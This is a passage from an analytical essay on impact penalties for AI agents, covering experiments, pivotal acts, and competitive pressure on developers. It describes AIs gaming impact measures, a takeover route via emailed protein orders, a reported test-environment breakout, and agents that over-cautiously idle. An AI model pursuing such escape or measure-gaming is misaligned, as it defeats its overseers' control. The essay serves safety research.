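4. The agent spends a million steps learning Q-values for this reward, which then stay fixed.
5. A new agent trains on the real task for 3.9 million steps with the AUP penalty, while λ rises from 0.001 to 0.1.

The gradual rise matters because an agent that faces a large λ too early learns to stand still before it has learned the task.

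The main comparison was with an agent trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, on the task reward alone. A "naive" agent was penalised for every cell that differed from the starting state.

| Task | AUP's reward | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | Naive agent, compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build, few green cells | slightly above PPO | 28% | less reward |
| Remove red cells | about equal to PPO | about 75% | less reward, fewer side effects |
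| Build, more green cells | below PPO | 63% | less reward, fewer side effects |
| Build while yellow cells spawn at random | 111% of PPO | 39% | usually no reward at all |

AUP did worst when more green cells surrounded the building work. It earned less reward than PPO, still caused nearly two thirds as much damage, and took about 780 steps per episode compared with PPO's 472. The naive agent's low side-effect scores in the first three tasks are a little misleading. Nothing moves by itself in those tasks, so penalising every change from the starting state is almost the same as penalising the quantity that the experimenters measured. This no longer held with random spawning, and the naive agent wandered erratically.

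It is odd that a penalised agent should ever earn more task reward than an unpenalised one. If both were perfect optimisers, this would be impossible, since the unpenalised agent maximises exactly that reward. Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that avoiding side effects must lower performance. Turner and colleagues replied that this may hold for optimal behaviour but needn't hold for learned behaviour. They suspected that the penalty was acting as a shaping reward, an extra signal that steers a learner towards good behaviour sooner. In the easy building task, PPO levelled off after about 2 million steps. The AUP agent started on the task only at step 1.1 million and caught up with PPO at step 2.5 million, so it needed about 1.4 million steps of task training.

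They left this as a hypothesis, and the extra reward didn't appear consistently. In a separate set of runs on the easy building task, the penalized agent with the same default settings earned 98% of PPO's reward and caused just over half of its side effects. In the main comparison, it had earned slightly more reward than PPO and caused 28% of its side effects. Results also varied with the randomly generated levels. It is safer to conclude that the penalty reduced reward little or not at all in three of the four tasks, and did reduce it in the fourth.

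AUP also used more computation than PPO, taking 8 GPU-hours per run instead of 6. The penalty affects only what the agent eventually learns to do, so the agent can still destroy green patterns while it is learning.

The settings from the gridworlds didn't fully carry over. The agent grew more cautious when the final λ was 0.5 and stopped moving at higher values. These values aren't comparable with the earlier ones because this version doesn't divide the penalty by Scale. The agent did well with one auxiliary reward but badly with four or eight, which surprised Turner and colleagues because more had been better in 2019. Most of the tests used the eight levels the agent had trained on. When every episode used a new level, an autoencoder that kept 16 numbers instead of one still seemed to reduce side effects without lowering reward.

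### A penalty that adjusts itself

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, William Overman and Mohsen Bayati (2026) adapted the AUP penalty to language-model agents. They adjusted λ during use and let any numerical score, such as a rating from a smaller language model, replace the auxiliary Q-values.

At each step, the main agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility $U$. One of them is a safe default $a_0$. A set of overseers scores every action, and the penalty adds up how far their scores depart from the scores they gave the default:

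$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0) \right|$$

The system takes the action with the highest $U - \lambda_t\Delta$, where $\lambda_t$ is the penalty strength at step $t$. It then learns whether the action was a violation ($\ell_t = 1$) or not ($\ell_t = 0$) and updates the penalty strength:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

α is the violation rate the operator will accept, and η scales each update to λ. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a violation raises λ by 0.285 and each clean step lowers it by 0.015. It therefore takes 19 clean steps to offset one violation, so the increases and decreases balance when 1 step in 20 is a violation.

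Overman and Bayati proved a bound on the violation rate after $T$ steps:

$$\text{violation rate} \;\leq\; \alpha + \frac{(\bar{\lambda}-\lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{T}$$

$\bar{\lambda}$ is the strength at which the agent always takes the default, and $\lambda_0$ is the starting strength. If $\bar{\lambda}$ is 3 and $\lambda_0$ is 0, the numbers above give a bound of 8.7% after 300 steps and 5.4% after 3,000. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary. It assumes that the default is never a violation, that at least one overseer scores every other action differently from the default, and that somebody finds out whether a violation occurred. Delayed or noisy reports of violations loosen the bound.

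This does address the problem of choosing λ, but for a different kind of harm from the one Armstrong and Levinstein worried about. The controller can correct for violations only after observing them. For any target above zero, it also lowers λ after every step without a violation, so it keeps moving back towards the next one. An operator can accept that when the violation is bad code that someone can remove, but Overman and Bayati say their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

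Their main experiment used 300 real software issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. For each issue, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a short-effort, a medium-effort and a long-effort patch. The short-effort patch was the default, and utility was proportional to effort. About half of the long-effort patches contained a planted security flaw. Ten overseers, all instances of the weaker model Claude Haiku 4.5, rated each patch after seeing four random files from the project.

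The last column of the table is calculated for comparison. It gives the average share of issues a system would solve if it ignored the overseers and chose randomly between the short-effort and long-effort patches, with the odds set so that it deployed the same share of flawed patches.

| Setting | Flawed patches deployed | Issues solved | Issues solved by a random mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
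| α = 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| α = 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| α = 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| α = 15% | 14.0% | 16.7% | 16.3% |
| α = 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| α = 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The controller did what it promised and kept the rate of flawed patches within about 4 points of every target. The cost was high. With a 5% target, the system solved about half as many issues as the unpenalised agent, and only 2.3 points more than it would have by always taking the default. (The unpenalised figure flatters the agent somewhat, because a flawed patch that passes the tests counts as a solution.)

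The random mix does almost as well as the controller. The overseers' ratings added between one and four solved issues out of 300. The controller still has the advantage of not needing to know in advance how often patches are flawed, but most of its safety here came from choosing less ambitious patches in general. Part of the reason may be that the penalty uses an absolute value, so a patch that the overseers consider *cleaner* than the default is penalized as much as one they consider worse by the same amount. The results table also omits the policy of always choosing the medium-effort patch, which never contained a planted flaw and would have been a useful comparison.

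The system was also too cautious in an earlier version of the experiment. The best-rated patch had a flaw in about 30% of cases, but with a 5% target the system fell back on the default in 66% of all cases. More than half of those fallbacks must therefore have happened when the best-rated patch had no flaw.

Overman and Bayati also ran experiments on two text adventures from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that labels unethical choices such as stealing and deception. The default was the available action with the fewest violations, and the system was penalized only for violations it could have avoided. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 steps.

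| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0.0% | 35.0 | 0.0% | 250.0 |
| α = 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| α = 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| α = 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The strictest target reduced reward by about 27% in both games. The loosest caused no measurable loss in the first game but a 21% loss in the second, so only the first fits the suggestion that ethical play often coincides with high reward. Here too, another method may sacrifice less reward than a penalty. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) found that prompting a Llama 2 agent to behave well reduced its violations on the same benchmark while its score stayed similar.

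The most direct comparison with the original AUP took place in a gridworld where animals are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. Both agents used the same penalty, built from Q-values, but one kept λ fixed at 0.2 while the other adjusted it. The adjustable agent earned a reward of 70 and the fixed agent 62, at nearly equal violation rates (22.9% and 22.5%). The adjustable agent was bolder in winter and waited less in both seasons. In a pair of 70-step examples, it did less harm than the fixed agent in summer (61 against 88) but more in winter (55 against 19), so its total was slightly higher. The controller counts the steps on which any animal is harmed, not the number of animals harmed, so it can hit its target without reducing the total.

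### Penalties during training

The calibrated penalty acts on an agent that has already been trained, whereas *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) penalizes language-model agents during training. Its penalty isn't strictly an impact measure, because a designer lists the forbidden actions and a program detects them. But the paper does measure how a language model's usefulness changes when it is trained with a penalty for how it does its task.

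Li and Shi trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a penalty for destructive commands on TerminalBench, where the agent types real commands into a computer. Violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. The agent didn't become passive either. It issued about 13 productive commands per episode, compared with about 4 for the unpenalised agent. Task success was 9.7% with the penalty and 12.2% without. Li and Shi call this equal because the gap is well within the variation between runs, but the model succeeded so rarely that the test could easily have missed a loss of a fifth of its successes. Simulated customer-service and system-administration tasks were more informative. Agents trained only on outcomes solved them but broke a rule in nearly every episode, while the penalised agents kept a high success rate with almost no violations.

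When Li and Shi removed the reward for success and kept only the penalty, in every run the agent stopped solving tasks. This is the idleness Shah's objection describes, but their full method avoided it. That method also gave the agent credit for following the rules, started from a few demonstrations of compliant behaviour, and phased out the extra signals once the agent complied. Without these additions, the results were unreliable.

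Their analysis also suggests how a penalty can speed up learning, as Turner and colleagues suspected it had in SafeLife. In the training method they used, the agent attempts the same task several times and learns only from differences between the scores. Without a penalty, if every attempt fails, all the scores are 0 and the agent learns nothing. If some of the failed attempts used a destructive command, a penalty lowers their scores, and the agent at least learns to avoid that command.

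### Where the penalty was cheap

A penalty reduces task performance only slightly when the agent can do its task without disturbing the things that the penalty protects. In Options, the agent can spare the crate by taking a slightly longer route. In the easy SafeLife task, the green patterns are mostly beside the area where the agent builds. Current language-model agents also seem able to cause fewer side effects on office tasks without completing fewer of them, since *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) found that rates of unauthorised side effects varied 4.7-fold between models that completed their tasks about equally often. These results are good evidence for the modest aim, because they suggest that a robot or a software assistant can probably avoid many small accidents with a tolerable loss of performance.

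Impact penalties reduced performance more when they conflicted with the task. With more green cells around the building work, a small gain in reward became a loss. In the software experiment, the patches most likely to solve the issue were also the more ambitious ones, and limiting flaws to 5% removed most of the benefit of the extra effort. Neither result proves Shah's general claim, because better overseers might have separated good patches from flawed ones with much less loss of performance. But those overseers would have to know what a security flaw looks like, and the original random rewards were supposed to make that kind of information about values unnecessary.

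The experimenters also knew in advance which side effects to count. SafeLife's score covers only green cells, so an agent could have disrupted everything else on the grid and still scored perfectly. Tasks involving a crate, a building site or a software patch also require very little change to the world outside them. To test the ambitious aim, an experiment would need a task that an agent can complete only by transforming most of its environment, and a catastrophe that transforms the environment by a similar amount.

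## Could a low-impact agent carry out a pivotal task?

Some people feared that somebody would eventually build an AI that kills everyone, and they hoped a low-impact agent could do one task large enough to prevent it. Yudkowsky calls such a task a pivotal act.

According to *Pivotal act* on Arbital, the online encyclopedia where Yudkowsky published much of his work on AI, a pivotal act is an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The definition deliberately excludes curing cancer, proving the Riemann Hypothesis and making a billion dollars on the stock market, because these would leave the danger from AI unchanged. Yudkowsky pictures AI development as a dealer turning over cards until an ace appears, where red aces are good superintelligences and black aces are disastrous ones. A card that changes the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal, while one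 that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal.

In one example, an AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. The researchers could then do a century of unhurried work on AI safety in under four days.

Yudkowsky saw low impact as one part of making such a plan safe. *Task AGI*, another Arbital page, describes an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with broad abilities) that carries out orders of limited scope, each of which takes a bounded amount of effort. The page lists low impact among the subproblems. The hope was that building this kind of AI, instead of one that pursues long-term goals on its own, would turn an "impossibly difficult" problem into an "insanely difficult" one and still leave the AI powerful enough for a pivotal act.

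### A limit or a minimum

The objection is that an agent can't both be low-impact and prevent a catastrophe, because preventing one changes the future enormously and a low-impact agent avoids enormous changes.

Yudkowsky himself wrote in *Low impact* that an AI that helps stop hostile machines from turning the galaxies into paperclips has, in a sense, a vast impact on those galaxies. An agent penalized for that impact might choose the version of the plan that is least likely to work. It might also carry out the plan and then release devices that create hostile AIs at random, to restore the original level of risk.

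The objection is sound if low impact means a fixed limit on everything the agent changes. But Yudkowsky's car-painting AI has to paint every car pink and *otherwise* change as little as possible. Suppose a careful way of doing a pivotal task has an impact of 105 and a reckless way has an impact of 600. An agent with a limit of 10 can do neither, but an agent that picks the lowest-impact plan that completes the task chooses the careful one. Similarly, in a sample instruction for a pivotal AI, one forum contributor requests the ability to shut down unsafe AI projects with as little disruption to the existing order as possible.

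With this kind of instruction, the designer loses a safe default. If only a reckless plan works, the agent carries it out, whereas the agent with a limit does nothing. The minimizing agent also has to separate the wanted consequences of success from the unwanted ones, as with the self-replicating paint. Yudkowsky suggested that operators could approve a short list of further consequences. For a cancer cure, the list might include people noticing that they feel healthier and a larger population using more resources. Such a list would be much harder to write for an act meant to change what every AI developer in the world can do.

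### Weak pivotal acts

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky went further and claimed that no task is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to be pivotal. He wrote that a sponge is very safe, but building one doesn't stop Facebook AI Research from destroying the world six months later. His usual example of a sufficient act was to "burn all GPUs", the chips developers use to train AI. He offered this as a mild overestimate of the power a real pivotal act would need, not as a recommendation.

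Yudkowsky argues that people can't stop every dangerous AI project by themselves, because the developers they would have to stop are about as capable as they are and don't want to be stopped. They therefore need an AI that can do things they couldn't work out how to do, and such an AI wouldn't be weak enough to be harmless. He compared it to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its operators actively maintain its design. The AI couldn't practise the task either, because people would notice the first failed attempt to burn all GPUs.

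The weakest step in the argument is the inference that if people can't do something now, only a dangerously powerful AI can. A system might make the task possible because it is cheap, fast or excellent in a single field, without being able to outwit people in general. Yudkowsky's main evidence against this is that people in his community had looked for a weak pivotal act and nobody had named one. That is some evidence, but it comes from a small group who mostly considered acts by a single AI project.

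The claim is also about weak agents, but a low-impact agent in Yudkowsky's sense is powerful. If it is safe, that is because its design restrains it. So even if Yudkowsky is right, a low-impact agent could still carry out a pivotal task. But its impact measure would have to restrain a system capable of killing everyone, and would have to work the first time.

### Exempting the message

Armstrong and Levinstein wanted to keep the limit and still get a large effect. In the simplest design in Armstrong and Levinstein, the AI sends people a message, and the impact measure ignores whatever follows from it. Their earlier formula becomes

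$$R = \max_{w} \left| P(V_w \mid X, O) - P(V_w \mid \neg X, O) \right|$$

As before, $X$ means that the AI is on, and $V_w$ lists the tracked variables in world $w$. The new term, $O$, is the message. If the AI is off, a simple device sends a random message, so any message has at least a tiny chance of going out in both cases.

Both probabilities are now conditional on people having received $O$. Anything they do in response occurs in both cases and cancels out. If the AI also breaks into other computers, that happens only when the AI is on, so the penalty still applies. The design therefore confines the AI's influence to the message but doesn't make the message safe.

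Armstrong wrote in *High impact from low impact* that a special channel of this kind "feels like cheating", and he offered the asteroid scheme as an alternative. No message is exempt in that scheme, but Alice, the AI that supplies the laser's x-coordinate, counts her effects only in worlds where Bob isn't supplying the y-coordinate. At least in the published version, this doesn't depend on tricking her, as some commenters thought it did. Alice may be almost certain that Bob is running, but she gives no weight to the worlds in which he is when she counts her effects.

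The table lists the measured impact of four things Alice could do, where 0 means almost none and 1 means very large. Bob is in fact running in every case.

| | Every effect counts | Message exempt | Only effects with Bob off count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the correct coordinate | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sends it and escapes onto the internet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sends a message that leads people to build something deadly | 1 | 0 | 1 |
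| Sends the coordinate and builds a robot that misbehaves only if Bob is on | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The asteroid scheme is better than the exempt message because it also blocks messages that are dangerous by themselves. The last row shows what Armstrong, in *High impact from low impact continued*, called the critical flaw. Alice's rules guarantee that the robot is harmless when Bob is off, but not when he is on.

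To fix this, Armstrong suggested penalizing Alice if a hypothetical superintelligence could work out from her output that she is assuming Bob isn't on. The superintelligence would know that she is assuming some event hasn't happened, but not which event. With this penalty, a robot with no trace of Bob in its programming should behave equally well whether he is on or off. Armstrong thought the idea had potential but still had flaws.

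Armstrong returned to the problem in *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact*, where the two AIs write the motivation of a robot that explores before anyone aims the laser, instead of outputting coordinates themselves. Alice considers only worlds without Bob, so this works only if her idea of harmless behaviour also applies in worlds with him. But the rule "do nothing if Bob is off, start a nuclear war if he is on" fits every world she considers. The rule looks artificial to a person, but Armstrong and Levinstein knew of no easy way to exclude such rules formally.

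### What else gets through

A commenter on Armstrong's asteroid post found a problem that matters more as the task becomes more important. Alice measures her impact in worlds where the laser misses and the asteroid hits the Earth, so harm that would come after the impact date counts for very little. In the commenter's example, the AI runs a Ponzi scheme to pay for more computers and recruits only people who won't ask for their money back before the asteroid arrives. If the asteroid would kill everyone, Alice's measure ignores nearly everything she does to the people who survive because of her. Pivotal tasks have this problem because their purpose is to prevent something that would otherwise end human history.

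Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, raised a different problem in a comment on Armstrong's 2017 post *Paper on reduced impact ideas*. If people already have a mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, they don't need the scheme, because they can give the calculation to a system that does only mathematics. If the AI has to work out the physics for itself, a "correct" coordinate might affect the world through a mechanism nobody intended.

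The form of the message matters too. A six-digit coordinate carries about 20 bits of information, which leaves little room for manipulation, while a fifty-page research plan leaves a great deal. In Yudkowsky's standard story of an AI takeover, the AI needs only email. It sends DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then persuades somebody to mix the proteins into the first stage of a tiny factory. He thought that an AI much smarter than people could probably escape control just by producing outputs that people look at. The two-AI scheme would penalize such a message if it did its damage with Bob off, but the simpler design, which exempts the message, would let it through.

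### Making luck more likely

In another of Armstrong and Levinstein's designs, the AI gives stock market advice. If the advice works, its owners announce a year later that it was good. The measure compares two worlds in which they make this announcement. In the first, the AI chose the stock, and in the second, a random process did. The AI has low impact if the first world looks like the second, in which the owners got lucky.

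Armstrong and Levinstein call this a probability pump. Suppose the owners choose one of a thousand stocks and announce success only if it beats all the others. A random choice would succeed one time in a thousand. The AI can make success far more likely, but the same result could have happened without it.

They wanted success by luck to be not too unlikely, which rules out most pivotal tasks. If the owners have a one-in-a-million chance of announcing success falsely, through error or fraud, and the AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the right stock by luck, then real luck is a thousand times as likely as a false announcement. The AI's world therefore has to resemble one in which the owners really got rich. But if the task needs ten such choices in a row, the chance of succeeding by luck falls to 1 in 10³⁰. A false announcement is then far more likely than a true one, and the AI can have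 a low measured impact by leaving a world in which people merely believe that it succeeded.

The design therefore works best when people have already drawn up a short list of options and can recognize success. It might help a research team choose among a thousand proposals for making AI safe, but it wouldn't write a new one.

### An agent with restricted abilities

Designers could also limit what the agent is able to do, instead of penalizing what it changes. Yudkowsky noted in *Limited AGI* (2017) that an AI built for limited tasks may need only limited powers. Designers could then keep it from searching for dangerous plans, which seems safer than letting it search and hoping it picks a good one. But almost any task becomes easier for an agent that increases its own abilities, so designers would have to remove that incentive in many places.

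Yudkowsky also doubted that an AI's abilities can be separated. He argued in *AGI Ruin* that nobody can build a system that drives red cars but not blue ones, because both take the same skill. According to *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Nate Soares and John Wentworth share his view that nobody can securely cripple an AGI in one field without ruining it altogether, while Christiano and the staff of the major AI companies do not.

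Two of Arbital's examples show the difficulty. One is a system that can output only machine-checkable proofs of theorems people chose in advance. A computer checks each proof and deletes it, so people learn only that the theorem is provable. This is extremely safe, but nobody has found a way to save the world by learning that particular theorems are provable. The other is an AI that isn't allowed to model human minds in detail but can invent and build molecular machines. This is the AI that runs fifty researchers at high speed, so it can carry out a pivotal act, but it also has the technology that Yudkowsky expects a hostile AI to use to kill everyone.

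Other people hope for something in between. One researcher who debated the point with Yudkowsky didn't expect an AI capable of groundbreaking science to be narrow, but hoped it would be much worse at taking over the world than at science. He observed that computers easily beat people at chess because evolution didn't prepare people for that kind of thinking, and said the same might be true of curing cancer. Yudkowsky thought intelligence and goal-directed planning were too closely linked for an AI's abilities to be so uneven. A commenter on an unrelated forum post, *Feature request for the Nonlinear Library*, suggested hiding enough facts about physics and human biology from the AI to prevent a takeover, and using only solutions that people can test.

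Testing solutions is the most promising part of these proposals, since people can often check an answer that they couldn't have found. Hiding facts from the AI is harder to combine with a pivotal task, because an AI that designs brain scanners, for example, needs to know a lot about human biology. These restrictions could also replace the impact measure, in which case the hope for a safe pivotal agent would no longer depend on low impact.

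### Adding up small contributions

Perhaps no single agent needs to do anything pivotal. Low-impact agents could each do a modest piece of work within their impact limits, and people could combine the results to produce a large effect.

On Arbital's page on pivotal acts, Yudkowsky is sceptical about contributions of this kind. A system that proves theorems would advance mathematics, and mathematics can help AI safety research, but so can many other things. He worried that if researchers could justify a project by its small addition to a large amount of good, they would do the ordinary research that universities would have done anyway.

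This is a good reason to be careful about priorities, but small contributions could still add up. A card that raises the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 51% removes one fiftieth of the remaining risk. If each later contribution also removed one fiftieth of the risk that remained, about 80 of them would reduce it from 50% to 10%. This assumes that the contributions are real and don't overlap, which Yudkowsky doubts.

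Harm can add up in the same way. Armstrong and Levinstein warned that a series of low-impact AIs could have a large combined impact. Yudkowsky credits Armstrong with an especially difficult case, in which two AIs share a task and either would finish it alone if the other stopped. Each concludes that doing nothing would hardly change the outcome, so it measures its own impact as almost zero, however large their combined impact is. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed making each AI indifferent to the existence of the others, but they called this a patch, not a general solution.

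Turner wanted a measure under which the combined impact of several agents never exceeds the sum of their individual impact budgets. This would help, but a million agents with a budget of 1 each could still have a total impact of a million. Somebody would have to control the number of agents and what people do with the agents' work.

### Wei Dai's two standards

Wei Dai suspected that impact measures would work in toy models but not in the real world, because what counts as a harmful side effect is too complicated to capture easily. He thought AUP avoided some of this difficulty by aiming to prevent only catastrophic side effects. He distinguished systems that are "safe for general use" from systems that are "safe enough to use for x-risk reduction", where x-risk means the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. He complained that researchers often didn't say which standard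 they meant.

An AI that meets only the lower standard may still do serious damage. Dai concluded that if AUP is the only thing making an AI safe, people should use that AI only to reduce the risk of extinction, where the benefit is large enough to justify some lesser harm. In Dai's view, inventing a better widget or making somebody more successful in life isn't worth the possible harm.

The goals that justify AUP's remaining dangers are the ones most likely to need a large impact, so a low-impact agent would be too risky for ordinary work and too restricted for the work that justifies the risk. The SafeLife results slightly weaken the first claim, since AUP also reduced small accidents there. But SafeLife is a simple game, so the results don't show that AUP would make an AI safe enough for a business to use every day without other protection. The claim that a low-impact agent would be too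 restricted depends on whether reducing the risk of extinction really requires a single large act.

### A world that is already changing

Christiano thought low-impact agents were designed for the wrong situation, but he didn't object that they were too weak for a pivotal act. He argued that people would need low impact if they could build an AI that would radically transform the world, had all decided not to, and mainly worried about transforming it by accident. He considered this a coherent situation to plan for, but quite unlikely and certainly unprecedented. He allowed that somebody very pessimistic about other approaches might still see it as the best hope.

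In the gradual decline he considered more likely, people would have to rely on AI to get anything done and could no longer choose where they were going. They might realize how little they understood but feel unable to pause, because they wouldn't trust others to give them time. A low-impact agent could work perfectly without making such a world any safer, because if catastrophe came, it would not be caused by an AI having a larger impact than it was supposed to.

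Turner's reply that impact limits would slow things down works only if nearly everyone uses them. His more promising reply was that low impact, together with part of the theory that other researchers were developing, might make it possible to build oracles, which only answer technical questions. People could then use the oracles to solve the rest of the alignment problem. He admitted that using their answers wouldn't be low-impact by default, and planned to describe a way around this later. Until someone finds one, oracles have the same weakness as Armstrong and Levinstein's exempt message, because the danger may be in the answer.

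Although Christiano emphasizes gradual failure, he agreed with Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. He also seems to have become less confident that takeoff will be slow. A comment in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reports that he had come to give only a 40% chance to a slow takeoff, in which the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. A faster takeoff would leave less time for gradual drift, but it wouldn't make a voluntary standstill any more likely.

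### Does safety need a pivotal act?

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argued against the whole plan in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He agreed that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world allows other projects to continue after the first safe one, somebody will probably build an unsafe one, but he disagreed that the first group should therefore use its AI to destroy everyone else's hardware. Long before that point, he argued, an AI company will develop surprising abilities that it can demonstrate to influential outsiders, who can then help regulate the technology.

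Critch also thought that merely planning such an act does harm. Rivals who expect an attack will hurry and take more risks. The company would have to hire people willing to sabotage others, and those people might distrust each other. He wanted humanity to have ways of shutting down runaway AI, but he didn't want AGI developers to prepare them.

A later post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, accepts Yudkowsky's claim that there are no weak pivotal acts but argues that many institutions could bring about a pivotal *outcome* together. Its example is a much more secure internet with a network of devices that emit electromagnetic pulses to disable any hardware running a rogue AI. Some groups could design the devices and others install them, so that no single actor would change the whole world at once.

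Yudkowsky replied that Critch's proposal was less frightening only because it was vaguer. He asked who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He wrote that he had used burning all GPUs as his example in order to be frank about how scary such measures are. Another commenter doubted that the monitoring could be secure, because a system that detects rogue AI has to process complicated data from everywhere and accept frequent updates, which gives a superhuman hacker many ways in. Some parts of a shared effort may therefore need an AI as powerful as the one Critch hoped to avoid.

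The response to Critch that is most useful for low-impact agents came from a commenter who described a trade-off between technical and political ability. A group that can persuade governments to act can use a weaker AI, which is safer to test and align. Low-impact agents could do much of the technical work such a group needs. But, as another commenter said, "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, and this approach doesn't help someone who thinks governments won't listen.

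Other critics wanted to drop the term altogether. One argued that it encourages people to look for heroic actions, whereas a nuclear power plant is kept safe mostly by many layers of protection that stop small failures from spreading. He accepted that firefighters can sometimes save the plant. A defender of the term answered that AGI is too new for general lessons about complex systems to help much. In his view, events will not lead gradually to a good future on their own, so someone has to deliberately take major action. Another participant was willing to give up the term but still insisted that a plan explain how the world gets out of the period of greatest danger. He thought many vaguely helpful plans would fail even in combination.

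Defenders also pointed out that a pivotal act doesn't have to be unilateral. Governments could agree to a moratorium on dangerous AI, and AI could supply the tools to enforce it long enough to matter.

Much of the disagreement depends on how well ordinary defences can work. One participant thought the key question was whether a rogue AI could launch powerful attacks that responsible actors could prevent only by doing something catastrophic or politically unthinkable themselves. If so, well-behaved AI throughout the economy may not be enough, and somebody may have to stop rogue systems from being built. The objection to low-impact agents is strongest in this case. Otherwise, secure software, vaccines and better monitoring could each remove part of the danger, and low-impact agents could help produce them without any one agent changing the course of history.

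## Would developers deploy low-impact agents against unconstrained rivals?

Low-impact agents can contribute to ordinary defences only if developers deploy them. A company that restrains its agents puts itself at a disadvantage to rivals that can still sell agents without an impact penalty. How much this matters depends on what the company gives up.

### Three costs

One drawback of low-impact agents is overhead. In a post on his website, turntrout, Turner listed computation, implementation time and training time. A large company would hardly notice the extra computation that AUP needed in SafeLife. The search for λ could add more overhead. If every setting needs its own training run, a developer who starts at λ = 1,000,000 and keeps halving it until it is below 0.5 trains 22 agents to get one.

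A penalised agent may also do the same jobs less well. In the experiments so far, the penalty has reduced the agent's successes by anywhere from zero to about half.

The remaining loss is the work an agent declines because it would change too much. The experiments didn't measure this, since all their tasks were small. Suppose a company's agents could do a hundred ordinary jobs worth $1 million each and one enormous project worth $100 million. If a penalty makes them earn 5% less from the ordinary jobs and rules out the project, the company's income falls by more than half, from $200 million to $95 million. A test on ordinary jobs would show only the 5% loss.

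Better engineering can reduce overhead and lost performance, but it can do little to recover forgone projects, because the penalty is meant to make the agent decline them.

### The impact knob

In his 2021 interview on AXRP, Turner argued that competition could make even a correct impact measure fail. He imagined that each developer has an AGI, a goal for it, and a knob that sets how much impact it may have. Turning the knob up corresponds to lowering λ. Even if nobody knows how to turn it up far enough safely, every company is under pressure to turn it up a little more. Many companies make this decision independently, and Turner said he expected "that knob to get turned too far in that world." One company going too far could be very bad for everyone.

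He was relying partly on competition and partly on the unilateralist's curse, which applies even without competition. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes situations in which any one of several people can take a step that affects them all. Even if they all care only about the common good, the most optimistic person decides what happens. In 1859, a wealthy grazier named Thomas Austin had a dozen or two rabbits brought to Australia, expecting little harm. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't, but it took only one, and rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

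If each of $N$ people has a probability $p$ of mistaking a harmful step for a good one, and their errors are independent, the probability that somebody takes it is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^N$$

Bostrom and colleagues considered a step with a true value of −1, which people estimate with a typical error of 1. Each person has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging the step to be beneficial. The chance that at least one person makes this mistake is about 50% with four people and 58% with five.

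The same arithmetic applies to λ. In the earlier example, where the safe range was 0.056 to 0.5, a careful developer might aim for the geometric mean, about 0.17, which is three times the lower limit. Suppose every developer does this but misses by a random factor, and that one standard deviation is a factor of about 1.7 in either direction. The table gives the probability that at least one developer sets λ low enough for the agent to choose a catastrophe.

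| Width of the safe range | 1 developer | 5 developers | 20 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| factor of 3 | 16% | 58% | 97% |
| factor of 9 | 2% | 11% | 37% |
| factor of 27 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 3% |

A wide safe range therefore helps a great deal, and Turner's example of the buffering theorem guarantees only a factor of 3.

The developers in the table aren't competing. Suppose each wants a slightly bolder agent and aims for 0.10 instead of 0.17. This is still well inside the safe range of 0.5 to 0.056, but the probability that at least one of five developers goes too far rises from 11% to 58%.

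These figures hold only if developers make errors independently. But developers read the same papers and hire from the same pool of researchers, so they would often make the same mistakes. If they always did, the first column would apply to any number of developers, but any mistake would make every agent unsafe at once.

Turner had described an even simpler failure in a 2020 post on turntrout. He thought impact measures would probably be most useful in a world where people can build powerful AI but can't align it. People would somehow have to use low-impact agents to reach a stable, good future. Until they did, the first person to allow too much impact, or to discard the measure, "ends the game". This risk grows the longer the period lasts. If each of five developers has a 2% chance per year of discarding the measure, the chance that all five keep it for ten years is about 36%.

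Turner's remark is too strong for present systems. In July 2026, OpenAI models running without their usual safeguards broke out of a test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, OpenAI then reduced its models' connections to the internet. People can learn from an accident like this as long as they can recover from it, but Turner's remark is about systems whose accidents they couldn't recover from.

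### Replies to the argument

Developers who know about the unilateralist's curse can allow for it. The post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people wrongly treat it as a flaw that affects every group of agents. Bostrom and colleagues had already calculated how cautious a rational person should be. In their model, someone who shares the decision with three others should act only if they estimate the step's value to be at least one standard deviation above zero. If all four do this, the probability that somebody takes the harmful step drops from about 50% to 9%.

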